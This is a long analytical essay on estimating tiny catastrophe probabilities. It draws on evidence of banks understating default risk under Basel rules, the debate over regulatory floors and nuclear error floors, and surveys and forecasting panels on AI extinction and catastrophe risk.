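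The inequality doesn't supply P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails, which the paper calls the hardest part to estimate. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, a value of one in ten for this term would raise the total risk to about one in 10,000, while a value of one in a billion would leave the original estimate almost unchanged. Retraction rates don't help, because they measure how often arguments are flawed, not how likely a catastrophe is when they are. Many flaws also leave the conclusion intact. To estimate the term, an analyst has to decide how likely the catastrophe seemed before anyone made the argument. This is the same choice of prior that greatly affected the estimate after a record with no failures.

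The resulting minimum also differs from case to case. A second argument lowers it if the two could fail only for separate reasons, but if both rely on the same theory, an error in that theory could undermine both. The correction matters only for very small estimates. Ord and his co-authors note that it might change a risk of 10% to 10.001%. Their inequality gives a good reason to distrust a claim that some AI system has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, but it barely helps in choosing between estimates of 1% and 10%.

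## What the records of regulated industries show

The calculations so far treat an estimate that is too low as bad luck or an honest mistake. In regulated industries, however, the firm that makes the estimate is usually worse off if it is high. A bank that reports a higher probability of default (PD) has to hold more capital, and a developer that reported a high risk from its own AI system might have to delay a release. It therefore matters whether firms in this position understate their risk, and whether rules that push estimates up make them too high. Banks provide the best evidence, because researchers can compare their estimates with later defaults, or with other banks' estimates for the same borrower.

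### Estimates that affect capital and estimates that don't

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, but supervisors approved banks' models one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. In the meantime, a bank could have some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimate of the probability of default (PD) and others under the standard method, where its estimate did not affect the requirement. It reported a PD for both groups. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this staggered approval to study how banks estimate risk when the estimate affects how much capital they must hold.

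The data come from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, for the years 2008 to 2012. The sample had 1,603 banks, and the 45 that had applied to use their own models accounted for about half the loans. The main test compares estimates of the probability of default (PD) for firms that borrowed from two of these 45 banks in the same year, where only one bank's PD affected its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the same probability, since loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. The PDs that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. At the median PD of 0.38%, removing the gap would raise the capital requirement from 5.19% of the unsecured loan amount to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

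That comparison shows that the banks' estimates differed, but not which were accurate, so Behn and colleagues also compared PDs with defaults over the following year. Where PDs affected capital requirements, they averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. Where PDs didn't affect capital requirements, they nearly matched the default rate in 2008 and were slightly too high in the recovery that followed.

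The gap was widest among the borrowers that looked safest. The next table divides the 237,985 loan observations under the banks' own models into four equal groups by reported PD.

| Reported PD | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported PD | Capital based on reported PDs | Capital based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 8.8 | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
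| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5% | 14.3% |

(Capital is a percentage of the unsecured loan amount.)

In the safest group, banks reported an average PD of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. The group has about 59,500 observations, so there were roughly 315 defaults, compared with the 36 implied by the estimates. Some of these defaults involve the same firm owing money to several banks, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of all these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The safest group accounts for €24.4 billion of this.

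Part of this pattern would appear even if every bank were honest. Sorting loans by reported PD puts those with accidentally low estimates in the first group and those with accidentally high ones in the last. These chance errors alone would make the last group default less often than predicted, but it defaulted more often.

Raising the Basel floor from 0.03% to 0.05% would have done very little about any of this, because it adds at most 0.02 percentage points to any single estimate. The average for the safest group would have stayed below 0.08%, while the actual default rate was 0.53%. A floor would have had to be about 0.5% to close that gap on its own, and it would also have overridden every estimate in the second group and some in the third.

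### Several banks, one loan

American regulators collect data on large syndicated loans, which several banks share. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these data to compare the probabilities of default (PDs) that different banks gave for the same loan in the same quarter. Their sample covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's PDs were from the median PD for each loan. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above.

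Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default (PDs). Capital is usually measured by the Tier 1 ratio, which is a bank's core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. A ratio one percentage point lower was associated with PDs 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans whose median PD was 0.70%. When Plosser and Santos weighted the loans by size, the PDs of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by about one percentage point.

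The link between low capital and low PDs remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank only with itself over time. That comparison removes lasting differences in temperament, such as a relaxed attitude to risk that leads a bank both to hold little capital and to believe its borrowers are safe. Reverse causation would produce the opposite pattern, since a bank that reports lower PDs thereby raises its Tier 1 ratio. The link was also stronger for private companies, where less public information leaves more room for judgement. The PDs of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates they charged, so their loan officers may have known things that the PDs left out. The main findings also appear in the published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018).

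This study does not test whether the banks' PDs were accurate. A bank below the median might be right and the others too cautious. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. But the method does not require any defaults to have occurred, which makes it useful for other fields. If several organisations assessed the same AI system, the same comparison could show whether those with a stake in the answer gave lower numbers.

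Both papers also argue from the shape of the capital formula, in which capital rises steeply with PD for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Behn and colleagues conclude that banks gain most from understating the PDs of safe borrowers, and find the largest underestimates there. Plosser and Santos conclude that a bank has to understate a risky borrower's PD by more to save the same capital, and find that the link with bank capital is stronger for risky borrowers. Both can be true, partly because the units differ. Cutting a PD from 0.10% to 0.07% lowers it by 30% but by only 0.03 percentage points, while cutting it from 5% to 4.5% lowers it by only 10% but by 0.5 percentage points. Still, because the motive to save capital could explain either result, neither result supports it much, and the link between a bank's own capital and its estimates is much better evidence.

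### Losses on traded assets

Banks report a value at risk for their traded assets, which is a daily loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days. Anyone with the daily results can count how often losses exceed it. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's equity capital falls, its losses exceed the reported level substantially more often in the following quarter. The first draft (2014) reported three times as many violations after a fall of one standard deviation. The later abstract omits that figure, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the effect than on the multiple.

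Violations also occur when markets turn out wilder than an honest model predicted. Begley and colleagues separate the two causes in an equation that, in words, is

Actual risk − reported risk = error in the model's forecast + understatement due to incentives + chance

A crisis can, however, reduce a bank's equity and make its forecasts less accurate at the same time, and Begley and colleagues do find more underreporting when risk across the financial system is high. To separate deliberate underreporting from forecasting error, they use a threshold in the Basel rules where the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly, because forecasting errors should not change abruptly there.

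### Thin data or a motive

Data on market prices are plentiful, so if banks understate risk even in their trading books, a short record cannot be the only reason.

For loans, the two kinds of error are harder to tell apart, but they affect the average differently. Thin data make most estimates too low without making the average too low. With 1,000 borrowers and a true probability of default (PD) of 0.05%, most banks see no defaults in a given year and estimate zero. The others estimate 0.1% or more, and the average over many such banks is still 0.05%. An average that is too low across a large pool of loans therefore needs another explanation. It could be that all the banks learned from the same run of good years, but this does not seem to explain the German case, because the same banks' PDs for loans under the standard method were not too low over the same period.

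German supervisors approved the models in stages, and banks had to begin with the portfolios for which they had the most data. The models for those portfolios were better at distinguishing future defaulters from other borrowers, but they also produced the PDs that were too low. This suggests that thin data was not the main problem, because if it were, these PDs should have been the more accurate ones.

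Behn and colleagues also found that banks with less capital, and banks that depended more on lending for their income, gave the same firm a lower PD in the same year than other banks did. Banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans whose PDs affected capital requirements and 7.9% on other loans, which suggests they knew the loans with the higher rate were riskier. These rates were estimated from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample, but the difference also appears between loans to the same firm.

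When a portfolio moved to the new rules, the PDs of existing loans did not fall noticeably. But PDs for loans made in the 12 months after the reform were too low by a wider margin than PDs for loans made in the 12 months before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010. The approved model stayed the same, but Behn and colleagues suggest that banks became less inclined to enter unfavourable impressions that are hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's managers.

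The winner's curse could also produce low estimates of a firm's probability of default (PD), without any dishonesty. If five banks estimate the PD honestly but with random errors, the bank with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and gets the loan, so the register records the lowest of the five estimates. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out as a contributing cause, although it fits poorly with the higher interest rates. The same selection could occur in AI if the developer most optimistic about its own system tends to be the one that releases it, but the bank data cannot establish that this happens.

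The right correction depends on whether the error comes from limited data or from a motive to underestimate. The EBA staff paper on the PD floor derives a minimum from sampling error alone. More years of data would lower that minimum but would not remove a bank's motive. A floor limits how far a bank can understate PD, but the bank can still understate PDs that stay above the floor, or understate a different number. The German data contain a hint of the latter. Banks that estimated both loss given default (LGD) and PD had lower risk weights but higher loan losses than banks that estimated only PD, and from 2010 their PDs were less biased. They may have shifted their optimism to LGD, which supervisors find harder to check. The differences are not statistically firm once Behn and colleagues control for bank and borrower, so this evidence is only suggestive.

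These studies show a problem that a floor could correct, and in the German case they show that the actual floor was much too low to correct it. None of them compares banks that face a floor with banks that don't.

### Which loans the floors affect

The EBA's *Policy advice on the Basel III reforms* (2019) estimates how each part of the reforms would change the capital of European banks. Raising the PD floor would have a small effect overall, and a slightly larger one for loans to banks, other financial companies and large corporations, which rarely default. The EBA says the larger effect is intended, because banks have the least data on these borrowers.

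The LGD floors substantially affected loans to small and medium-sized companies, some consumer lending, and specialised lending, where a single asset such as a power station or a ship earns the money to repay the loan. These borrowers often pledge machinery, goods or unpaid invoices. After the 40% haircut on such collateral, the floor was often much higher than the bank's own estimate. The EBA tested the floors against the estimates banks were using at the time, and expected stricter LGD guidelines to change the effect.

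Covered bonds, which a bank issues against a pool of mortgages or similar assets, show the effect of the higher PD floor. With an LGD of 11.25% and a maturity of two and a half years, the lowest possible risk weight rises from 3.83% to 4.91%. On €10 million of bonds, the minimum capital rises from about €30,600 to €39,300. The increase would have been larger if the reforms had not also abolished a general 6% surcharge on modelled risk weights. The standard method requires €80,000, more than twice the minimum under the higher floor.

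Fixed values can also make capital depend heavily on how a borrower is classified. Some supervisors treat regional governments and local authorities like the central government, which is exempt from the floor, and others treat them like banks. The EBA estimated that the reforms would reduce capital by 10% for those treated like the central government and increase it by 78% for those treated like banks, mainly because a fixed LGD and a higher PD floor would apply only to the latter. A difference that large is due more to classification than to risk. The EBA recommended putting all of these borrowers in a separate category.

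All these figures measure how much capital changes when a floor applies, so we can't tell from them whether the bank's estimate or the floor was closer to the truth.

### The objection that few defaults may mean low risk

The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks and other financial firms, objected to the floors while the Basel Committee was still consulting on them. The IIF (2016) accepted that portfolios with few defaults are hard to model, but argued that losses are scarce partly because these assets are "by their very definition" relatively low risk. It added that floors raise the estimates for the strongest borrowers and leave those for the weakest unchanged, which seems backwards to a risk manager.

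A risky portfolio can also have few recorded defaults if the record is short, so the appeal to definition doesn't work. Of 26 banks whose disclosures the IIF examined, 19 reported an average probability of default below 0.05% for their top grade. A bank needs roughly 6,000 borrower-years without a default, as calculated earlier, to support such a figure from its own records.

The argument is much better for a bank with a long record. Suppose it has seen two defaults in 20,000 borrower-years. Its estimate is 0.01%, and the 95% upper bound is about 0.03% if defaults are independent. A floor of 0.05% overstates this bank's risk. The EBA makes a similar concession in a footnote, where it says that a portfolio with few defaults does not necessarily have little data for estimating PD.

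The EBA makes the same general case for floors as the Basel Committee, with particular stress on portfolios with limited data. It also supported a stricter measure that stops banks from modelling LGD for large companies and financial institutions, because a bank can observe LGD only on loans that have defaulted. The bank with 20,000 borrower-years knows a good deal about how often its borrowers default, but it has only two observations of what happens when they do. The industry's objection therefore has some force against a floor on probability but very little against a floor on severity.

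In the German results, the loans with the lowest reported probabilities of default defaulted almost nine times as often as the banks had predicted. This is also relevant to the objection but doesn't settle it, because most of the borrowers were ordinary companies, and the objection applies best to the large corporations and financial institutions that default least.

The IIF asked for floors on the average of a portfolio instead of on each loan. If half of a bank's loans have a PD of 0.02% and half 0.20%, the average is 0.11%, so a portfolio floor of 0.05% changes nothing. A floor on each loan raises the safer half to 0.05%. The portfolio version preserves the differences between borrowers, but it would let cautious estimates for risky loans offset optimistic ones for safe loans, and in Germany the estimates for safe loans were the worst. The final rules kept the PD floor at 0.05% for each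 loan. They set the LGD floor for loans secured by property or receivables at 10%, although the IIF had been willing to accept the 15% the Committee proposed.

### Fixed rules that overstate risk

The industry's best evidence of excessive caution concerns broad supervisory categories, not floors. For specialised lending, supervisors can require banks to sort loans into four categories with fixed risk weights. The IIF compared these weights with default rates that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had recorded for project finance. Projects rated A had a default rate of 0.13%, and lenders typically recovered about three quarters or more of their money. For five-year loans, this implied a risk weight of 32%. The lowest supervisory weight for a loan that long was 70%, more than twice as high. The comparison comes from an organisation that wanted lower requirements, and even a good record of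 project finance might not include its worst years. But a default probability of 0.13% is well above the Basel floor, so the floor would not have affected a bank allowed to use that estimate. The overstatement came from putting very different loans in one category.

Coarse rules can also rank risks in the wrong order. According to the IIF, the Committee's 2016 proposals would have given an unsecured loan to an airline a risk weight of 100%, and could have given a loan secured by one of the airline's aircraft a higher one.

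On average, though, the standard method may overstate risk by less than these cases suggest. The German loans still under that method had an average risk weight of 61.6%. Behn and colleagues put the banks' own PDs for the same loans, which were not too low, into the model-based formula and got 59.0%. The standard method was thus only about 4% more demanding than fairly honest modelling. Nearly all of its inaccuracy was in the risk weights for individual borrowers, which were too high for safe borrowers and too low for risky ones.

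### What happens to the reward for being safe

A floor reduces what a bank gains by lending to safer borrowers. Suppose a bank can make one of two unsecured loans of €10 million, with true PDs of 0.01% and 0.05% and an LGD of 40%. In the simplified capital formula used earlier, they require about €22,400 and €81,100 of capital respectively. If each euro of capital costs the bank ten cents a year more than borrowed money, the safer loan saves it about €5,900 a year in capital costs. It also saves €1,600 in expected losses. With a PD floor of 0.05%, both loans require €81,100 of capital, so the bank saves only the €1,600 and loses about four fifths of the benefit of choosing the safer borrower.

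A 0.05% floor on estimated default probability makes all borrowers safer than that alike for capital purposes, so the bank has a reason to look for the riskiest among them. If a riskier borrower pays even slightly more interest than its extra expected losses, the bank does better to lend to it. The effect is limited because the bank still bears its own losses and because most companies are above the floor, where differences in risk still affect capital.

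Banks respond to incentives of this kind. When a German bank's portfolio moved to the model-based rules, the capital requirement fell by about one percentage point of the loan amount. Behn and colleagues found that banks then increased lending in these portfolios by about 8% more than in portfolios still waiting for approval. Banks with their own models also expanded lending most to firms with low PDs, as the regulators had hoped, although those PDs were the least reliable. None of these studies measured how banks respond to the opposite change, a floor that makes safe loans more expensive, so the size of that response has to be inferred.

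Colliard, in a theoretical paper written at the European Central Bank, adds that a floor on risk weights also affects competing banks. Banks bound by the floor lend less, which raises interest rates. Lending then becomes more profitable for the other banks, which gives them a reason to adopt optimistic models of their own. Total risk could even increase. Colliard prefers penalties aimed at banks that report low risk weights. Plosser and Santos also favour stronger incentives for honest reporting, and cite the principle that the expected punishment must exceed the cost of honesty. In their data, no rule specified a penalty for a model that performed badly. They warn, however, that if regulators simply compare banks with each other, each bank may report what it expects the others to report.

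A penalty of this kind works only if somebody can later find out that the estimate was too low. A supervisor with data on thousands of loans can find this out within a few years. A floor applies beforehand, which is an advantage for an event that has never happened and that might leave no regulator to impose the penalty.

### Caution in environmental and nuclear regulation

A bank supervisor who overstates a risk mostly makes lending more expensive, but a regulator who has to choose between hazards can do harm by overstating one of them. Suppose an agency has money to clean up one of two contaminated sites. Scientists have studied the first site well and expect 40 cases of cancer, or 60 in a bad scenario. The second site is poorly understood, and they expect 10 cases but can't rule out 100. An agency that ranks sites by cautious estimates cleans up the second and prevents an expected 10 cases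 instead of 40. This happens because the agency applies more caution where less is known, as a margin of conservatism does. A fixed floor instead distorts the ranking by making all hazards below it look the same.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission prefers realistic estimates, which avoid this problem because they let analysts compare accidents. Yet nuclear engineering has a close parallel to the Basel floor in the debate over minimum values for joint human error probabilities. Many reactor accidents happen only if operators make several mistakes in a row. If each of three mistakes has a probability of one in 1,000 and they are independent, the chance of all three is one in a billion. But the same crew makes all three decisions, perhaps after misreading the same instrument. If whatever caused the first mistake has even a 1% chance of also causing the other two, the joint probability is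 about one in 100,000, 10,000 times higher.

Unlike the Basel figure, a minimum for the joint probability addresses a specific error, that of multiplying small probabilities without accounting for what the events have in common. The objection, as in banking, is that a minimum hides improvements below it. If the minimum were one in a million, a plant that improved its training and reduced the true probability from one in ten million to one in 100 million would get no credit, and the calculation could no longer show which improvements were worth making. Analysts who model the dependence directly can keep that information, but they need evidence about how often one mistake leads to another, some of which they can collect by watching crews in simulators. For a chain of failures that ends in an AI catastrophe, tests can supply evidence about single steps, but the dependence between the steps would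 still be largely a matter of judgement.

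## Surveys and forecasting panels on AI catastrophe

Researchers use surveys and forecasting panels to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. They ask specialists or experienced forecasters how likely an event is, sometimes once by email and sometimes over months of debate. The answers for this century range from far below 1% to more than 20%, partly because people disagree and partly because they have answered different questions on different scales.

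### How to elicit a probability

The first step is to define the event precisely enough for a stranger to decide later whether it happened, and to include a deadline in the definition. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel survey in May and June 2026 included a question on when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

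Participants then make a first estimate alone, because people who have heard a number tend to stay close to it and junior members of a group defer to senior ones. They also write down their reasons. If one forecaster gives 20% and another 0.5%, the reasons may show that the first counted any disaster in which AI played a part and the second only those that AI caused by itself. Once they agree on a definition, both can revise their estimates. Discussion is less useful if they simply average the two numbers.

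The Delphi method lets experts revise their judgments over several anonymous rounds, without meeting. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to question 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. In September 2025 the experts gave ratings and, if they wished, reasons. In October the researchers showed everyone charts of the ratings and the reasons, without names, and invited revisions. They repeated this in November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but the final answers are not independent, because everyone has seen the group's earlier ones. The forms also came pre-filled with each expert's previous ratings, so anyone short of time could leave them unchanged.

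The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) comes from Australian work on environmental and biosecurity risks, and researchers have since applied it to cyber risk from AI. Each expert first investigates the question and privately submits an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates without names, and the experts discuss what the question means, what evidence exists, and why someone might give a much higher or lower answer. Afterward, each expert privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging. Unlike in a Delphi study, the experts talk to each other directly and are not expected to reach a consensus.

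IDEA also has a four-step question meant to reduce overconfidence, here meaning ranges that are too narrow. For an unknown quantity, such as the number of serious cyberattacks next year, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally the chance that the range contains the true value. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to build a narrow range around it. Experts choose their own confidence level in the last step because, when researchers request a 90% range, the true value usually falls outside it much more than 10% of the time.

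The facilitator then stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common confidence level:

New distance from best guess = old distance × (common level / stated level)

Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 20 attacks and a range of 10 to 60, with 60% confidence in the range. To convert this to a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 1.5 (90/60). The lower distance grows from 10 to 15 and the upper from 40 to 60, so the new range is 5 to 80. This rough adjustment assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the range's width.

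When experts use IDEA to estimate the probability of a single event, facilitators normally stop after the first three steps. They leave out the fourth, in which experts state how much to trust their range, even though single-event probabilities are the kind of estimate that matters most here. The fourth step has no clear meaning for these estimates, because nobody can observe the "true" probability of an AI catastrophe and check whether it fell inside the range.

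No procedure has become standard. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the EU's code of practice requires developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, although experts do not agree on what these are. One obstacle they mention is that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance happen.

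### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. It published the 2024 results only in September 2026, so even the newest figures describe what researchers thought before 2025.

The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no time limit. A future in which everyone survived and lived comfortably but humanity had permanently lost control to machines could count. Newspapers that report the answer as a probability of extinction omit the possibility of disempowerment.

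The median answer was 5% in both a 2022 survey with 738 respondents and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778. For the latest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%.

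The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion may have changed much less. People tend to give round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and a small shift in opinion can double the median. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If about 2% of all respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%, and probably still 5%. The mean for the main question rose only from about 16% to 18%.

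AI Impacts assigns the three versions at random, so differences too large to be chance come from the wording. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version. The median was 10% for the version that named humans' inability to control AI as the cause and 5% for the general question, although the general question covers every catastrophe that the narrower one does. Naming a cause probably makes the event easier to imagine.

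Wording affects forecasts of progress even more. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2042 for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For an even chance that every occupation would be automated, the median was 2098. The two dates should be close together, since occupations are made up of tasks. A group whose answers differ by 56 years on almost the same question has probably not formed a precise view of extinction risk either.

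The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used a much stricter definition and a much longer procedure. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier competitions). Participants made estimates alone, then debated in teams and tried to persuade each other. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median probability that AI would cause this by 2100 was 0.38% for 88 superforecasters and 3% for 29 AI experts, a gap that months of debate did little to close. For extinction by 2030, the medians were 0.0001% and 0.02%.

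The AI experts gave 3% for human extinction by a set date, while the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that the experts were less worried than the researchers.

### Mass death and large financial losses

The tournament also covered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median probability that this would happen by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts, so both groups thought it several times as likely as extinction.

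The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public in regular waves. The survey of May and June 2026 used the same threshold of 10% of humanity but asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. By 2030, AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks in the rapid one. With slow progress, the median expert gave a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

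These are conditional forecasts, so an overall estimate also needs the chance of each scenario. Someone who accepted the experts' figures for 2100, gave rapid progress a 25% chance and treated every other case as slow would get 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. In their written reasons, most participants accepted that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

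Forecasters consider a smaller disaster far more likely than human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public gave 35%. General optimism about AI therefore doesn't explain why superforecasters gave lower probabilities of extinction than experts did in 2022.

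In the Delphi study, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm from 2025 to 2030 for each risk in their own field. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. If governments and companies took no new measures, the mean probability of reaching this level was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. It was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, the highest figures fell to about 12%, and none of the 24 was below 5%.

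A million deaths is a much greater harm than a loss of $100 billion. Even at $1 million per life, the deaths would amount to $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues originally set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm. A 21.5% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome is therefore not directly comparable to a 3% chance of extinction.

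Adding up the 24 probabilities also does not give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they all had one shared cause, it could be as low as 10%. The experts did not estimate this combined probability.

| Event | Survey and respondents | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI | Persuasion Tournament, 2022: superforecasters / AI experts | 2100 | 0.38% / 3% |
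| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI Impacts, December 2024: AI researchers | None | 10% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Persuasion Tournament, 2022: superforecasters / AI experts | 2100 | 2.13% / 12% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | LEAP, 2026: experts, slow / rapid progress | 2100 | 2% / 10% |
| Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | Saeri and colleagues, 2025: experts, highest of 24 risks | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
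| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | LEAP, 2026: experts / superforecasters | 2050 | 62% / 70% |

(Results are medians unless marked otherwise.)

The two most recent sources are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance that the smaller disaster, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it happens by 2050 gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. This disaster needs to cause only 50 deaths or meet the same $100 billion threshold as in the Delphi study, so it should be more likely than a Delphi catastrophe measured in deaths or money. Yet the Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from one risk alone. The Delphi study also counted intangible harms and reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up. Both explain some of the difference. Its panel was probably also more worried to begin with.

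### Percentages, odds and rounding

After the Persuasion Tournament, its organisers tested whether the answer format affects people's estimates. Members of the public who expressed the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in 100,000, gave far lower probabilities than those who used percentages.

People who think a risk is tiny often write 1% on a percentage scale because it looks like the smallest answer available. To express a chance of one in ten million, they would have to write 0.00001%, which hardly anyone does unprompted. The scale therefore acts as an unintended floor, which no regulator chose and readers of the survey cannot see.

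The odds may still be wrong, because most people have no feeling for the difference between one in a million and one in 100 million, and any examples of rare events that accompany the question, such as lightning strikes, can pull answers down. The experiment is better evidence that the public has no stable numerical view of very small risks. Experienced forecasters are more comfortable with small numbers, as the superforecasters' 0.0001% shows. In the tournament, the middle 90% of answers on human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

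Rounding can raise or lower an estimate, but the errors do not cancel. Suppose 100 people all believe that a risk is 0.01%, and half of them write 1% and half write 0%. The first group is too high by 0.99 percentage points and the second is too low by 0.01, so the mean is 0.5%, fifty times what everyone believes. The median is a hundred times too high if 51 people write 1%, and zero if 51 write 0%. Floors in banking exist to prevent estimates of zero.

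Some survey respondents answer 50% to mean that they have no idea. If one in ten does this, the mean will be at least 5%, even if everyone else answers zero.

This may have slightly affected the Delphi results. With practical measures in place, the probabilities of catastrophe for all 24 risks lay between 5% and about 12%, although the subjects ranged from misaligned AI to environmental harm. Someone distributing 100 points over five boxes may be reluctant to leave the last one empty, and five points may seem a modest amount to put there. Readers can't tell from the published averages how much of each 5% came from this habit, so it would be risky to treat them as proof that no AI risk is below 5%.

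### Who answers

A survey with a 10% response rate can be badly wrong if the people who answer differ from those who don't. In AI Impacts' 2024 sample, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If only 30% of the researchers who did not reply would have given that answer, the true share for everyone invited would be about 32%. AI Impacts argues that critics underestimate how robust its methods are, and worried researchers may not be more likely to reply. It also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. The published results don't show whether their absence raises or lowers the median.

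Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with a median of 10%, because a person can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something more immediate. But it suggests that many of AI Impacts' respondents would not have given a probability of extinction unless asked.

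Selection is a more obvious problem in the Delphi study. Some experts nominated themselves, and of the 826 whom the researchers invited through channels they could track, 163 completed the survey. Experts rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People who specialize in a danger usually know the most about it, but they may have chosen to specialize in it because they already thought it was large. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

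An organiser's choice between recruiting specialists and forecasters can determine much of a panel's result. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. With 11 people at each figure, the mean would be about 10%. With two at the higher figure and 20 at the lower, it would be about 2%.

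Individual statements in the press are even weaker evidence. The Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania) describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, which the non-profit Palisade Research published. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

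Language models offer an easy way to get many more answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question, and the median answer was 10%. The paper cautions that the models' answers are not independent and probably echo their training data, which include published surveys of experts. The answers therefore add very little to the human surveys, and including them in an average would largely count those surveys twice.

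### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's shorter-range questions that have resolved so far, and both groups underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the median specialist had expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

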